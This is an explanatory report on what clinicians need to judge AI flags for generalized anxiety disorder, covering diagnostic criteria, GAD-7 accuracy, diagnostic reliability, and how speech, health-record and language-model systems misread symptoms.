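# What clinicians need explained when an AI system flags a diagnosis such as generalized anxiety disorder

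## Generalized anxiety disorder, AI flags and explanations

Generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) is a mental disorder in which a person worries excessively about many everyday matters, on most days for months, and finds the worry hard to control. Barnhill (2026) reports in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* that it affects about 2% of people worldwide, and 3 to 4% in the United States in any one year. It is twice as common in women as in men. No blood test or scan detects it, so clinicians diagnose it by talking to the person and comparing what they hear with published criteria.

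An artificial intelligence (AI) system can use a questionnaire, health record, speech recording or therapy transcript to flag a client as probably having generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) or needing an assessment for it. The therapist still has to judge whether the client has GAD or whether something else accounts for the symptoms. An explanation, meaning information that comes with the flag about why the system produced it, should help with that judgement. Whether it can help depends on how diagnostic manuals define GAD, how reliably clinicians recognize it and what data the system had.

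### The diagnostic criteria

Clinicians in the United States work from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its current edition, the DSM-5-TR of 2022, keeps the six criteria that the American Psychiatric Association's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2013) sets out for the fifth edition. To receive the diagnosis an adult must meet all of them:

- **A.** The person has excessive anxiety and worry about a number of events or activities, such as work or school performance, on more days than not for at least six months.
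- **B.** The person finds the worry difficult to control.
- **C.** At least three of six symptoms go with the worry: restlessness or feeling on edge, tiring easily, difficulty concentrating, irritability, muscle tension, and disturbed sleep. Some of these must also have lasted for most of the six months.
- **D.** The anxiety, worry or physical symptoms cause significant distress, or impair the person's work, social life or other important areas of functioning.
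- **E.** No drug, medication or medical condition accounts for the disturbance. The manual's example of a medical condition is hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid gland.
- **F.** No other mental disorder explains it better.

Criteria A to D describe what the client experiences, and a careful interview can cover them. E and F require the clinician to look for explanations other than GAD. Under F, the clinician distinguishes GAD from other disorders largely by what the client worries about. Worry about having another panic attack suggests panic disorder, worry about other people's judgement suggests social anxiety disorder, and worry about having a serious illness suggests illness anxiety disorder. Barnhill notes that people with GAD usually have multiple worries, such as money, health, car repairs and chores, rather than a single dominating one, and that these worries often shift over time.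 Most people with GAD also have at least one other psychiatric disorder, such as major depression, so distinguishing GAD from other disorders (the differential diagnosis) often ends with two diagnoses.

The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11) defines GAD more loosely than the DSM. Its definition, which the French medical catalogue CISMeF's *Generalised anxiety disorder* reproduces, requires marked anxiety on more days than not for "at least several months". The anxiety may be excessive worry about multiple everyday events or general apprehension with no particular object. The accompanying symptoms include over-activity of the sympathetic nervous system, such as a pounding heart, which is not among the DSM's six. *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*, which compares ICD-11 with ICD-10, adds that the new edition drops the fixed six-month rule and the required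 number of symptoms. ICD-11 also no longer excludes GAD when the person meets the criteria for panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who has had general anxiety for four months might therefore qualify under ICD-11 but not under the DSM. If a flag reads "GAD" without naming the manual, the clinician can't tell which definition it uses.

### The GAD-7 and what its score leaves out

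Many flags begin with the GAD-7, a questionnaire that the client fills in alone in a few minutes. It asks how often, over the past two weeks, seven problems have bothered the person: feeling nervous or on edge, being unable to stop or control worrying, worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness that makes it hard to sit still, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 21. The usual cut-off is 10, which a person can reach by having five of the problems on more than half of the days, or three nearly every day and a fourth on several days.

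A score above the cut-off is not a diagnosis, because the questionnaire doesn't cover all the diagnostic criteria. Teferra and Rose (2023), in *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts*, point out that the questionnaire's two-week period suggests a temporary condition, whereas the diagnosis requires six months. They still use the cut-off as their working definition of GAD because earlier validation work supports it. Two bad weeks before an operation can produce the same total as two ordinary weeks in a chronic disorder. Four of the DSM's six symptoms (fatigue, poor concentration, muscle tension and disturbed sleep) also have no item of their own among the questionnaire's seven. Nor does the score address criteria E and F, so it can't show whether a client feels on edge because of worry, an overactive thyroid, too much caffeine or the early stage of a depression.

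### How far clinicians agree on GAD

A therapist who doubts a flag would like to compare it with the right answer, and for GAD the right answer is unusually hard to pin down. The best-known test of this took place while the DSM-5 was in preparation. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, had two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual manner and without knowledge of any earlier diagnosis. After the interview each clinician completed a computer checklist of criteria. The researchers then measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

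κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for GAD was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.36), based on the one site that studied it with enough patients, the University of Pennsylvania. On the trial's own scale, values from 0.20 to 0.39 are "questionable". Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.28 for major depressive disorder.

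About 20% of the patients at the Pennsylvania clinic received the GAD diagnosis. Two clinicians who each gave it at random to 20% of their patients would agree 68% of the time, mostly because both would usually leave it out. A kappa of 0.20 raises that figure only to about 74%. If one clinician has diagnosed GAD, the chance that the other does too is roughly 36%, with a range of 22% to 49% across kappa's confidence interval.

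Regier and colleagues attribute the low reliability mostly to comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one person. For example, one clinician might record PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and GAD, while another decides that PTSD covers all of the symptoms. The two then agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. The trial also admitted patients with mixed or unclear presentations, whom earlier trials had often excluded. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, added that anxiety and depression can fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient's symptoms may have changed by the second interview (Psychiatric News, 2012). The new wording of the criteria does not explain the low reliability, because Regier and colleagues found much the same reliability when they analysed the GAD data under the older DSM-IV criteria.

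Written cases rule out that last possibility because every reader sees the same text. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries two written cases each, from a set of nine, and asked them to choose from 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which runs on the same scale as kappa, was 0.48. Psychiatrists did not agree with one another significantly more than trainees did, and years of experience made no significant difference. For the case written to depict GAD, 73% of the doctors chose an anxiety disorder and 17% a depressive disorder. The 73% overstates agreement on GAD because the researchers also counted panic disorder and agoraphobia as correct.

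Other studies report better reliability. Boberg and colleagues list earlier kappas for anxiety disorders or GAD of 0.45, 0.76 and 0.72, the last from the DSM-III (1980) field trials. Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano (2018), in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses*, found that the ICD-11 guidelines as a whole gave more reliable diagnoses than their ICD-10 equivalents. The 0.20 estimate comes from one clinic and has a wide interval around it. Still, when a system and a therapist disagree about GAD, two competent therapists might well have disagreed about the same client, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is right.

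### What the systems read

The simplest flags come from questionnaires. A program adds up the GAD-7 answers and flags everyone who scores 10 or above, or a statistical model combines the answers with age, sex and other scales. The therapist can look at the same answers, and can redo the sum by hand if the flag depends only on the total.

AI systems that flag diagnoses from health records use data collected for other purposes, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions, test results, and the number and dates of appointments. Developers train a model on past patients to reproduce a label, which is the answer they treat as correct. In health records, the label is usually a diagnosis or billing code that a clinician entered. The model learns which patterns tend to go with that code, but the data don't include what the clinician was thinking when they entered it.

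Speech is a third source. Teferra and Rose recruited 2,000 people online, had them fill in the GAD-7, and then asked each to talk to a camera for five minutes as if persuading an interviewer to give them their dream job, a task that reliably makes people somewhat nervous. They trained a language model to predict, from automatic transcripts alone, who had scored above the GAD-7 threshold. The model reached an area under the curve of 0.64, which means that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of people, one above the threshold and one below, 64 times in 100. The figure would be 50 by chance, and it was 58 for an older method that counts words by category. No clinician diagnosed the participants, so a flag from this model would be a guess at a questionnaire score, which can only suggest a diagnosis.

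Larger language models can process a whole conversation without special training. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, tested this on 553 research interviews of about 15 minutes, in which American adults answered five set questions about the previous day, a difficult experience, how they had coped, and other recent events good and bad. The labels were stronger than a questionnaire score because they came from the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, in which an interviewer works through the criteria in a fixed order. The models had to decide whether each person had a major depressive episode, PTSD or an anxiety disorder. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy above 80% in each category, but how good that is depends on how many of the interviewees had each condition. GAD was not a separate category,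 so a "yes" for anxiety did not distinguish it from panic disorder or social anxiety. The standard prompt also told the models to answer yes or no and added, "Do not include any reasoning or explanation." One-word answers make sense for a benchmark because they are easy to score, but they would give a therapist nothing to check.

Questionnaire scoring is routine in clinical practice. The two language-based systems were research projects when they were published. Teferra and Rose worked with paid online volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues presented their system as groundwork for later clinical use. The results do not show how either system would perform among people who have come to a clinic for help.

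### Screening, triage and diagnosis

The same output can be used for screening, triage or diagnosis. Screening means finding the people who should have a full assessment in a group where most do not have the disorder. Triage means deciding who should be seen first and by what type of service. Diagnosis means deciding which disorder, if any, explains one person's symptoms.

Each purpose needs a different justification. A screening flag is justified if an interview is worth the time, and it can be wrong fairly often without much harm, provided that the interview follows. A triage flag needs evidence of severity and urgency, which the name of the disorder hardly supplies, because a client with mild GAD can wait longer than a client in an acute crisis with no diagnosis. A diagnostic flag needs the most support because it has to address criteria E and F. Problems start when an output that a developer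 built for screening is worded as a diagnosis in a client's file. "GAD-7 above threshold, assess" and "probable GAD" may come from identical data, but only the first makes it obvious that someone still has to assess the client.

### What makes a model understandable

"Explainable AI" is a loose term in psychiatric research. Many papers use it to mean only that the researchers ran a popular technique, usually one that ranks the model's inputs by importance. The TIFU framework (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), proposed in 2023, replaces the term with a testable standard, under which a model counts as understandable if it is both transparent and interpretable.

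For transparency, a model's inputs, and whatever the model turns them into before making its prediction, should either match how clinicians already think of them or relate to one another in ways that make clinical sense. Age and a GAD-7 score easily meet this standard. A language model converts a sentence into hundreds of numbers, which meet it only if the developer can show, for instance, that clients with similar complaints get similar numbers.

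Interpretability concerns the step from those inputs to the output. The framework accepts any one of three ways to achieve it: the developer can state the calculation in terms a person can follow, the model's internal weights have a clinical meaning, or the clinician can vary the inputs and watch how the output responds. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, satisfies all three. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to a total z, and converts z into a probability:

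p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A probability of 0.78 corresponds to a z of about 1.27, or odds of roughly 3.5 to 1. If the weight for "worries on most days" were 0.69, the symptom's presence would double the odds regardless of the other inputs, and a clinician could ask whether doubling is reasonable.

Large neural networks rarely offer that. The framework recommends confining the opaque part to an early stage and keeping the final step simple. In a transcript system, a language model might rate how far the client's words express uncontrollable worry, low mood or fear of panic, and a short, readable formula would combine the ratings. The therapist could check a rating against the session and dispute it. A likely objection is that a few ratings may lose information that made the large model accurate. The proposal acknowledges that some models would then have to stay opaque and describes them as poor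 candidates for high-stakes use.

The third route to interpretability seems too lenient. Changing the inputs of an opaque model and watching the output change gives a clinician a feel for its behaviour, but doesn't show why it flagged this client. An understandable model can also be wrong. The framework treats validity and reliability as separate requirements, and they are hard to meet for GAD because a second clinician would often not repeat the first one's diagnosis. A formula trained on such diagnoses will reproduce them, even if it is easy to read.

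The proposal's more distinctive claim is about the direction of diagnostic reasoning. Textbooks run from disorder to symptoms: given GAD, expect poor sleep. A clinician with a client in the room runs the other way, from the symptoms to whichever disorder accounts for them best, which philosophers call abduction. In the language of probability, each candidate disorder D is weighed against the symptoms S like this:

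Pr(D | S) ∝ Pr(S | D) × Pr(D)

A disorder is more plausible the better it predicts the patient's symptoms and the more common it was to begin with. Clinicians weigh several disorders this way at once, so an explanation in the same form has to compare them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 70% of people with GAD and 70% of people with depression sleep badly. Poor sleep then doesn't favour either diagnosis over the other. But a model that learned to tell people with GAD from healthy people may still give sleep a large weight. The explanation "poor sleep raised the score" would then describe the model accurately but wouldn't help a therapist choose between GAD and depression.

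### An invented client

In an invented example, a 41-year-old client has a GAD-7 score of 13. She has been worrying for four months, since her job came under threat, and has poor sleep and palpitations. Her health record shows five visits to her general practitioner (GP) this year, no diagnosis of depression and no thyroid test. In the transcript of her session, she says "I can't switch off about the job" and "I wasn't like this before the summer". The AI system's output is "probable GAD, 0.78".

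Some of this evidence fits generalized anxiety disorder. Her score is above the cut-off, and being unable to switch off sounds like worry that is hard to control. Poor sleep is one of the DSM's six symptoms, though she would need two more. However, criterion A requires six months of worry about several things, and the evidence shows only four months of worry about her job. Palpitations are not on the DSM's list. ICD-11 does include them, and four months may be long enough under its definition, but it also describes the worry as being about multiple everyday events. Her five visits to the GP may be a sign of distress, depending on why she went. Criterion E has not been checked, since nobody has tested her thyroid, and she may have no diagnosis of depression only because nobody has asked about it.

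Her account also suggests adjustment disorder, a reaction to an identifiable stressful event, which the flag does not mention. According to the review *Adjustment Disorder*, symptoms must begin within three months of the event under the DSM-5 and within one month under ICD-11. Hers began when the threat to her job did. Both manuals allow the diagnosis only if no other disorder fits, so accepting GAD also rules out adjustment disorder. The useful comparison for her therapist is between those two, with a thyroid problem still to be checked. The flag's 0.78 does not show whether the system assessed either alternative or whether its inputs included the date of onset.

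## How an AI flag can misread symptoms

When an AI system wrongly flags a client for GAD, the client may have no notable anxiety, or may have anxiety with another source, such as a threatened job, depression or an overactive thyroid. An anxious client still needs help, and a therapist who dismisses the flag as a false alarm could miss the cause. Accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two errors, because they count each flag only as right or wrong.

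### A label that is not the disorder

A model trained to predict a GAD-7 score of 10 or more reproduces the questionnaire's errors. *Screening for Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Acoustic and Linguistic Features* (Teferra, Borwein and colleagues, 2022) cites validation figures showing that 89% of people with GAD score 10 or more and 82% of people without it score lower. Even a model that predicted the score perfectly would flag 18% of people without GAD and miss 11% of people with it.

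The early speech models' predictions were far from perfect. Teferra and colleagues analysed 1,744 recordings from the same online volunteers whose transcripts Teferra and Rose later used. They trained a logistic regression on voice features and counts of word types, none of which had a correlation above 0.13 with the GAD-7 score. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.59 in the paper's results tables but 0.57 in its abstract, and guessing would score 0.5. Both this model and the somewhat better transcript model of 2023 predate today's language models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but even a much better model would still have the problem with the label.

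Teferra and Rose also traced which words influenced their model's predictions. An "um" beside a silence, or a sentence that broke off after "I" or "and", shifted the prediction towards "anxious", while silent pauses within a well-formed sentence shifted it away. But the speakers were pitching themselves for a dream job, and their self-rated anxiety rose by 25% on average during the task. Their halting speech may reflect ordinary interview nerves.

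Teferra and colleagues suggest taking several speech samples from each person and using the majority result. If each prediction were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of 11 predictions would be right about 75% of the time. They acknowledge that samples from one person are not independent. More samples would also only bring the prediction closer to the questionnaire score, so someone who scores 13 because of a thyroid problem would still be wrongly flagged, and more consistently.

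Some developers use stronger labels. *Predictive modeling of depression and anxiety using electronic health records* (Nemesure, Heinz and colleagues, 2021) used labels from a two-stage assessment of French university students. The students answered screening questions about four typical GAD symptoms, and a medical provider then assessed anyone who reported at least two of them against the full DSM-IV criteria. A therapist can't tell from the words "probable GAD" whether a flag predicts the result of an assessment like this, a billing code or a questionnaire score, so the flag has to specify which. If it predicts a GAD-7 score and the client has already filled in the questionnaire, the flag gives the therapist no new information.

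### Symptoms that GAD shares with other disorders

Disturbed sleep, tiredness and poor concentration are three of the six symptoms in criterion C for generalized anxiety disorder (GAD), and three are enough to meet it. All three are also common in depression, and at least some of them are common in most of the other conditions a therapist has to consider. A record that mentions them is therefore weak evidence of GAD, though it is good evidence that someone is unwell.

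| Condition | What it can share with GAD | What points to it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | Poor sleep, fatigue, poor concentration, restlessness | Low mood or loss of interest for at least two weeks, with worry that comes and goes with the mood |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Poor sleep, poor concentration, irritability, feeling on edge | A traumatic event, then intrusive memories and avoidance of reminders |
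| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | Poor concentration, restlessness, sometimes poor sleep | Symptoms since childhood, in several settings, whether or not the person is worried |
| Adjustment disorder | Worry, poor sleep, poor concentration | An identifiable stressful event shortly before the symptoms began |
| Panic disorder | Feeling on edge, fear that something awful will happen | Sudden attacks that peak within minutes, and fear of the next one |
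| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | Repetitive, distressing thoughts | Intrusive thoughts or urges, often with rituals, rather than worry about everyday problems |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column concerns timing, events or the content of the person's thoughts, which a symptom count leaves out. Timing matters most for depression. Under the DSM, worry that occurs only during a depression doesn't justify a separate diagnosis of GAD, so the therapist needs to know whether the worry began before the low mood or continued after it lifted.

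Many people have several of these disorders at once. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested five language models on 555 interviews from the collection the group used in 2025. Structured diagnostic interviews had found an anxiety disorder in 150 participants, PTSD in 125 and major depression in 81, a total of 356 diagnoses among no more than 286 people. The anxiety label again combined GAD with other disorders, including OCD, so a "yes" for someone with OCD counted as correct.

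*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) tested for overlap more directly, though with depression rather than anxiety. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", applied them to the same 189 interviews, and compared their scores with a depression questionnaire. When participants scored below the questionnaire's cut-off but had many PTSD symptoms, more raters flagged them for depression than their depression scores alone predicted (a partial correlation of 0.36, and 0.23 in a second set of 86 interviews). Only 4% of the raters tracked depression significantly more closely than PTSD. However, the participants' depression and PTSD scores correlated at 0.84, so the data can't show whether the models confused the two conditions or the participants tended to have both.

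The therapist cannot detect this kind of error from a GAD score alone. The system would also have to show its scores for the rival conditions and which of the client's symptoms favour one condition over another.

### Physical causes

An overactive thyroid can cause nervousness, poor sleep and a racing heart, often with weight loss or discomfort in the heat, and a blood test detects it. An arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) can cause palpitations and light-headedness that feel like anxiety, and a short heart tracing can miss one that comes and goes. Steroids, stimulants, decongestants, some asthma inhalers and too much caffeine can make people jittery and sleepless, and so can withdrawal from alcohol or sedatives.

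A transcript includes any of this only if somebody brings it up. Health records may include more of it, but a model that uses them can still count a physical sign as evidence of GAD. Nemesure and colleagues built a model in which high blood pressure and the systolic reading (the upper of the two blood pressure figures) were among the six inputs that contributed most to the GAD predictions. They cite earlier research in which people with GAD were more likely to have high blood pressure. An overactive thyroid also tends to raise the systolic reading, so it could raise a student's GAD score. The model had 59 inputs, including heart rate and urine tests, but no thyroid test, caffeine intake or list of medications.

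An AI system may fail to use a relevant fact even when the patient has supplied it. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a patient and another a doctor, and used further models to look for mistakes. In one example, which involved a mistake about treatment rather than diagnosis, the simulated patient complained of anxiety and mentioned taking ibuprofen. The model playing the doctor proposed sertraline or a similar antidepressant and stated that there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut.

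The project catalogued 7,010 mistakes, of which 593 concerned differential diagnosis and 202 the choice of tests. When the researchers turned each mistake into a short written case, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated about half the mistakes in each of these two categories. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the repeated mistakes and confirmed 211 distinct ones. These figures don't give an error rate for real consultations, because the project set out to collect failures and made cases harder when both models got them right.

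To catch a missed physical cause, the therapist needs to see the test status of each possible cause beside the flag, for example "thyroid: normal in March" or "thyroid: never tested". Otherwise, the therapist can't tell whether a client's thyroid result was normal or is missing.

### Missing duration, impairment and context

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues had language models answer yes or no for each disorder, using interviews that did not include direct questions about symptoms or distress. For anxiety disorders, accuracy ranged from 49% for GPT-4o Mini to 72% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Because 73% of the participants had no anxiety disorder, answering "no" every time would have been a point more accurate than the best model. The best model also fell well short of the accuracy above 80% that the group had reported for every category in 2025. Across the four conditions tested, the models' answers correlated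 with the diagnoses at between 0.16 and 0.38, which is weak but better than guessing.

Zhu and colleagues then counted the words for symptoms, impairment, and protective circumstances (such as coping, family support or normal functioning) in the short rationale GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. Rationales for the anxiety cases the model missed contained more symptom words on average than those for the cases it caught (4.2 against 3.5), and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often detected the symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be coping. That would be a mistake for GAD, because criterion D requires distress or impairment, so a client who does her job well and has a supportive family can still meet it through distress.

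The symptom counts may support that conclusion less well than they seem to. One sample rationale, for depression, justifies a "no" by listing symptoms the person did not report. If the keyword search counted such mentions, the symptom counts for missed cases would be high simply because the rationales listed symptoms the model had ruled out. This objection applies less to the result for protective words. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the rationales show only what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

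How a system treats unmentioned symptoms can matter as much as what the client said. When Lin told the models to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent, the typical share of people flagged for depression fell by 27 percentage points. Developers of health-record models face the same choice with blank fields. Nemesure and colleagues were missing data for 20 of their 59 inputs, including one that was blank for 36% of the students, and filled the gaps with statistical estimates. If an explanation cites one of those inputs, the therapist may be seeing an estimate rather than a measurement.

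Context can also disappear when developers cut up a long conversation to fit a model's limits. In their 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues split interviews of about 3,000 words into overlapping pieces, had Llama 3 8B assess each piece, and averaged the results. With pieces of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), the model flagged 97% of the people with an anxiety disorder, but the reported accuracy of 29% implies that it flagged about 97% of everyone interviewed. With pieces four times as long, it flagged 80% of the people with an anxiety disorder and about 80% of everyone. Either way, it flagged people with a disorder hardly more often than people without one. Short pieces may make the problem worse by separating an anxious remark from whatever explains it, although the researchers did not test this.

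The therapist can detect these gaps only if the system reports "not recorded" separately from "absent". For GAD, this distinction matters most for when the worry began, how many things it concerns, and whether it causes distress or interferes with daily life.

### Inputs that stand in for something else

Nemesure and colleagues excluded psychiatric information because they wanted to find students whose anxiety or depression nobody had yet noticed. They had data on 4,184 students, 8% of whom had GAD, and tested the model on 1,255 students they had left out of its training. The AUC for GAD was 0.73. The model caught about two-thirds of the students with GAD and wrongly flagged 30% of those without it. Because far more students did not have GAD, only 16% of the flagged students had it.

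The two inputs that contributed most to the GAD predictions were vaccination status and marijuana use. For depression, they were public health insurance and satisfaction with living conditions. These inputs are proxies that predict a disorder without describing it, so a therapist could confirm them all without learning anything about the client's worry. Nemesure and colleagues suggest that vaccination status may reflect the poorer general health of people with GAD, and note that anxiety and substance use often occur together. They also say they can't rule out that the links with low social status came from bias in the original diagnoses.

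Age had a similar effect in the 2022 speech study. Of the participants in their twenties, 39% scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, compared with 6% of those aged 60 or over. When Teferra and colleagues added age to the speech features, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.64, while income and sex added almost nothing. Taking age into account is reasonable, but it means the model gives a younger person a higher score for the same speech.

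Models trained on billing codes may also pick up how often people seek care. Each appointment gives a clinician another chance to enter a diagnosis, so frequent visits can predict the code for GAD regardless of why the patient came in.

In a transcript, even the clinician's words can act as a proxy. Lin gave the models only the interviewer's side of each conversation, and they still ranked participants for depression slightly better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.59. Interviewers ask different follow-up questions depending on what they hear, and a therapist who suspects anxiety will ask more about worry. A flag based on that session may partly reflect the therapist's suspicion, yet look like an independent second opinion.

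The therapist would need to know how much the score depends on such inputs, which the system can show most simply by giving the score with and without them. If a client's score drops below the threshold when the system ignores her age and her number of appointments, the flag had little to do with her symptoms.

### Sex, age, language and culture

An average can conceal large differences between groups. These are the accuracy figures that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2026 for anxiety disorders:

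| Model | All | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 70% | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 68% | 56% | 63% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49% | 47% | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72% | 80% | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68% | 75% | 60% | 69% | 56% |

Four of the five models were 10 to 16 points less accurate for women than for men. The researchers write that the sex differences were smaller for anxiety than for depression, but GPT-4.1 Mini, the most accurate model overall, had a gap of 16 points for anxiety and 9 for depression. The accuracy figures don't show whether the models missed more women with anxiety disorders or wrongly flagged more women without one. Part of the gap could also exist because the disorders were more common among the women, since a model that usually answers "no" will be wrong more often in a group with more cases.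 The figures for race are less certain because only about a fifth of the participants were not White and the researchers had to combine them into one group. Only 40 participants were 65 or older.

The same speech feature can be linked to higher anxiety in one sex and lower anxiety in the other. In the 2022 study, women with higher GAD-7 scores used slightly more words about power (a correlation of 0.07), while men with higher scores used slightly fewer (−0.09). With so many features tested, correlations this small could be due to chance. If they are real, a single model for everyone would average them out.

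The effect of language is harder to judge because these studies hardly tested it. The speech models learned only from people whose first language was English. Teferra and Rose linked filler words, abandoned sentences and faulty grammar to an "anxious" prediction, but many people also talk this way in a second language. Automatic transcription got about 7% of words wrong in their tests, and may do worse with unfamiliar accents. In some communities, people describe anxiety mainly as stomach trouble, pain or exhaustion. The GAD-7 questionnaire has no items for these symptoms, so these people may score low despite having the disorder.

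To judge the risk that an AI flag will misread a client's symptoms, a therapist needs results for people like that client. Those results need to report missed cases and false alarms separately and give the number of people in each group.

### The choice of model

Flags vary partly because of which AI model is used, regardless of the client. In Lin's study, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between the participants accounted for 10.5%. In the second set of interviews, the figures were 26.2% and 13.0%.

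Two of the models ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But in a group of 100 people of whom 30 had depression scores above the cut-off, the first would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the second would flag 80 and miss only one. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so two models can have similar AUCs even if one scores everybody higher than the other. When Lin made the trivial change of reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. Resetting the thresholds with questionnaire scores from 40 local participants halved the disagreement between raters, but two raters still differed on about one person in five.

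Lin used open models with at most 21 billion parameters and did not let them write out any reasoning, so larger systems may be more consistent. Lin also used a self-report questionnaire for comparison, not a diagnosis. Still, a therapist can't tell from a single flag how much it depends on the model that produced it. To judge that, the therapist would need to see whether the result stays the same when the developer rewords the instructions or substitutes another model of similar accuracy.

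### The invented client's flag

Most of these errors could affect the 41-year-old client's flag, "probable GAD, 0.78". If the system learned to predict GAD-7 scores of 10 or more, the flag only repeats what her score of 13 already shows. Her five GP visits may have raised the probability, although she may have gone because of her palpitations. She may have said "I can't switch off about the job" in answer to a direct question about worry, in which case the therapist's question helped to produce the flag. The record lacks a thyroid test and any information about caffeine, medication, worries beyond her job or how she is coping at work.

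Of the three outcomes, "no notable anxiety" fits worst, given her score and her own words. The known facts fit anxiety that is not GAD, such as an adjustment disorder, better than GAD. GAD would become more likely if she had worried about money, health or her family for years and the threat to her job had only made the worry worse. A normal thyroid result would rule out one alternative but would not help the therapist choose between adjustment disorder and GAD.

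## What a probability of GAD means for one client

"Probable GAD, 0.78" means that the client has a 78% chance of having the disorder only if the system's probabilities were accurate where its developers tested it, and if GAD is as common among the therapist's clients as it was among the people in the training data. Where GAD is rarer, the same symptoms produce the same output, but the client's real chance of having it is lower.

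### From a test's accuracy to a client's chance

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it does not flag. The therapist instead needs to know how likely a flagged client is to have the disorder. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disorder. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the disorder is in the setting where the test is used.

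The GAD-7's usual figures, 89% sensitivity and 82% specificity at a cut-off of 10, come from *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006). Patients at 15 American primary care clinics filled in the questionnaire. Within a week, two mental health professionals who did not know the scores interviewed 965 of them by telephone and found GAD in 73, or 7.6%.

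Suppose a service gives the questionnaire to 1,000 people, 50 of whom (5%) have GAD. About 45 of those 50 and 171 of the 950 people without GAD will score 10 or more. Only 45 of the 216 people flagged have the disorder, a PPV of about 21%. If 30% of the 1,000 have GAD, the questionnaire flags 267 people with the disorder and 126 without it, and the PPV is about 68%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

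odds of GAD after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.89 / 0.18, or about 5. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A positive result raises the odds to about 5 to 19, so about 5 in 24 people who test positive, or 21%, have GAD.

The invented client's score of 13 is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the factor of 5 is an average over everyone above the cut-off, including people who score 20. Spitzer and colleagues found that 41% of patients with GAD and 13% of those without it scored between 10 and 14. A score in that range multiplies the odds by only about 3, so at a 5% base rate her chance of having GAD would be about 14%.

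Later research suggests that the questionnaire catches fewer cases than earlier estimates indicated. *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 15,274 participants and estimated a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 91% at a cut-off of 10, or the closest one available. The paper describes these as rough averages, since sensitivity ranged from 9% to 91% across studies and specificity from 60% to 99%. It also excluded studies of people seeking help in mental health settings, the people most therapists see.

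In those settings the GAD-7 seems to produce many more false alarms. *Psychometric Properties of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item (GAD-7) Scale* (Johnson, Ulvenes and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study of 1,082 psychiatric patients in which sensitivity was 74% and specificity only 54%. This is probably because psychiatric patients without GAD often have depression or another disorder that also raises the score. The table shows the PPV for each pair of sensitivity and specificity figures at three base rates.

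| Source of the accuracy figures | 5% have GAD | 12% have GAD | 30% have GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care (Spitzer and colleagues) | 21% | 40% | 68% |
| Pooled studies (Aktürk and colleagues) | 27% | 49% | 75% |
| Psychiatric patients (cited by Johnson and colleagues) | 8% | 18% | 41% |

Two studies come close to the extremes of this table. *Comparative Efficacy of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-Item Scale* (2014) tested 240 pregnant and postpartum women, many of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. Its figures imply that about 31% had GAD, as did 42% of those who scored 10 or more. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* reports a good specificity of 88% among adolescents in the general population, but GAD was so rare that only 7% of those who scored 10 or more had it.

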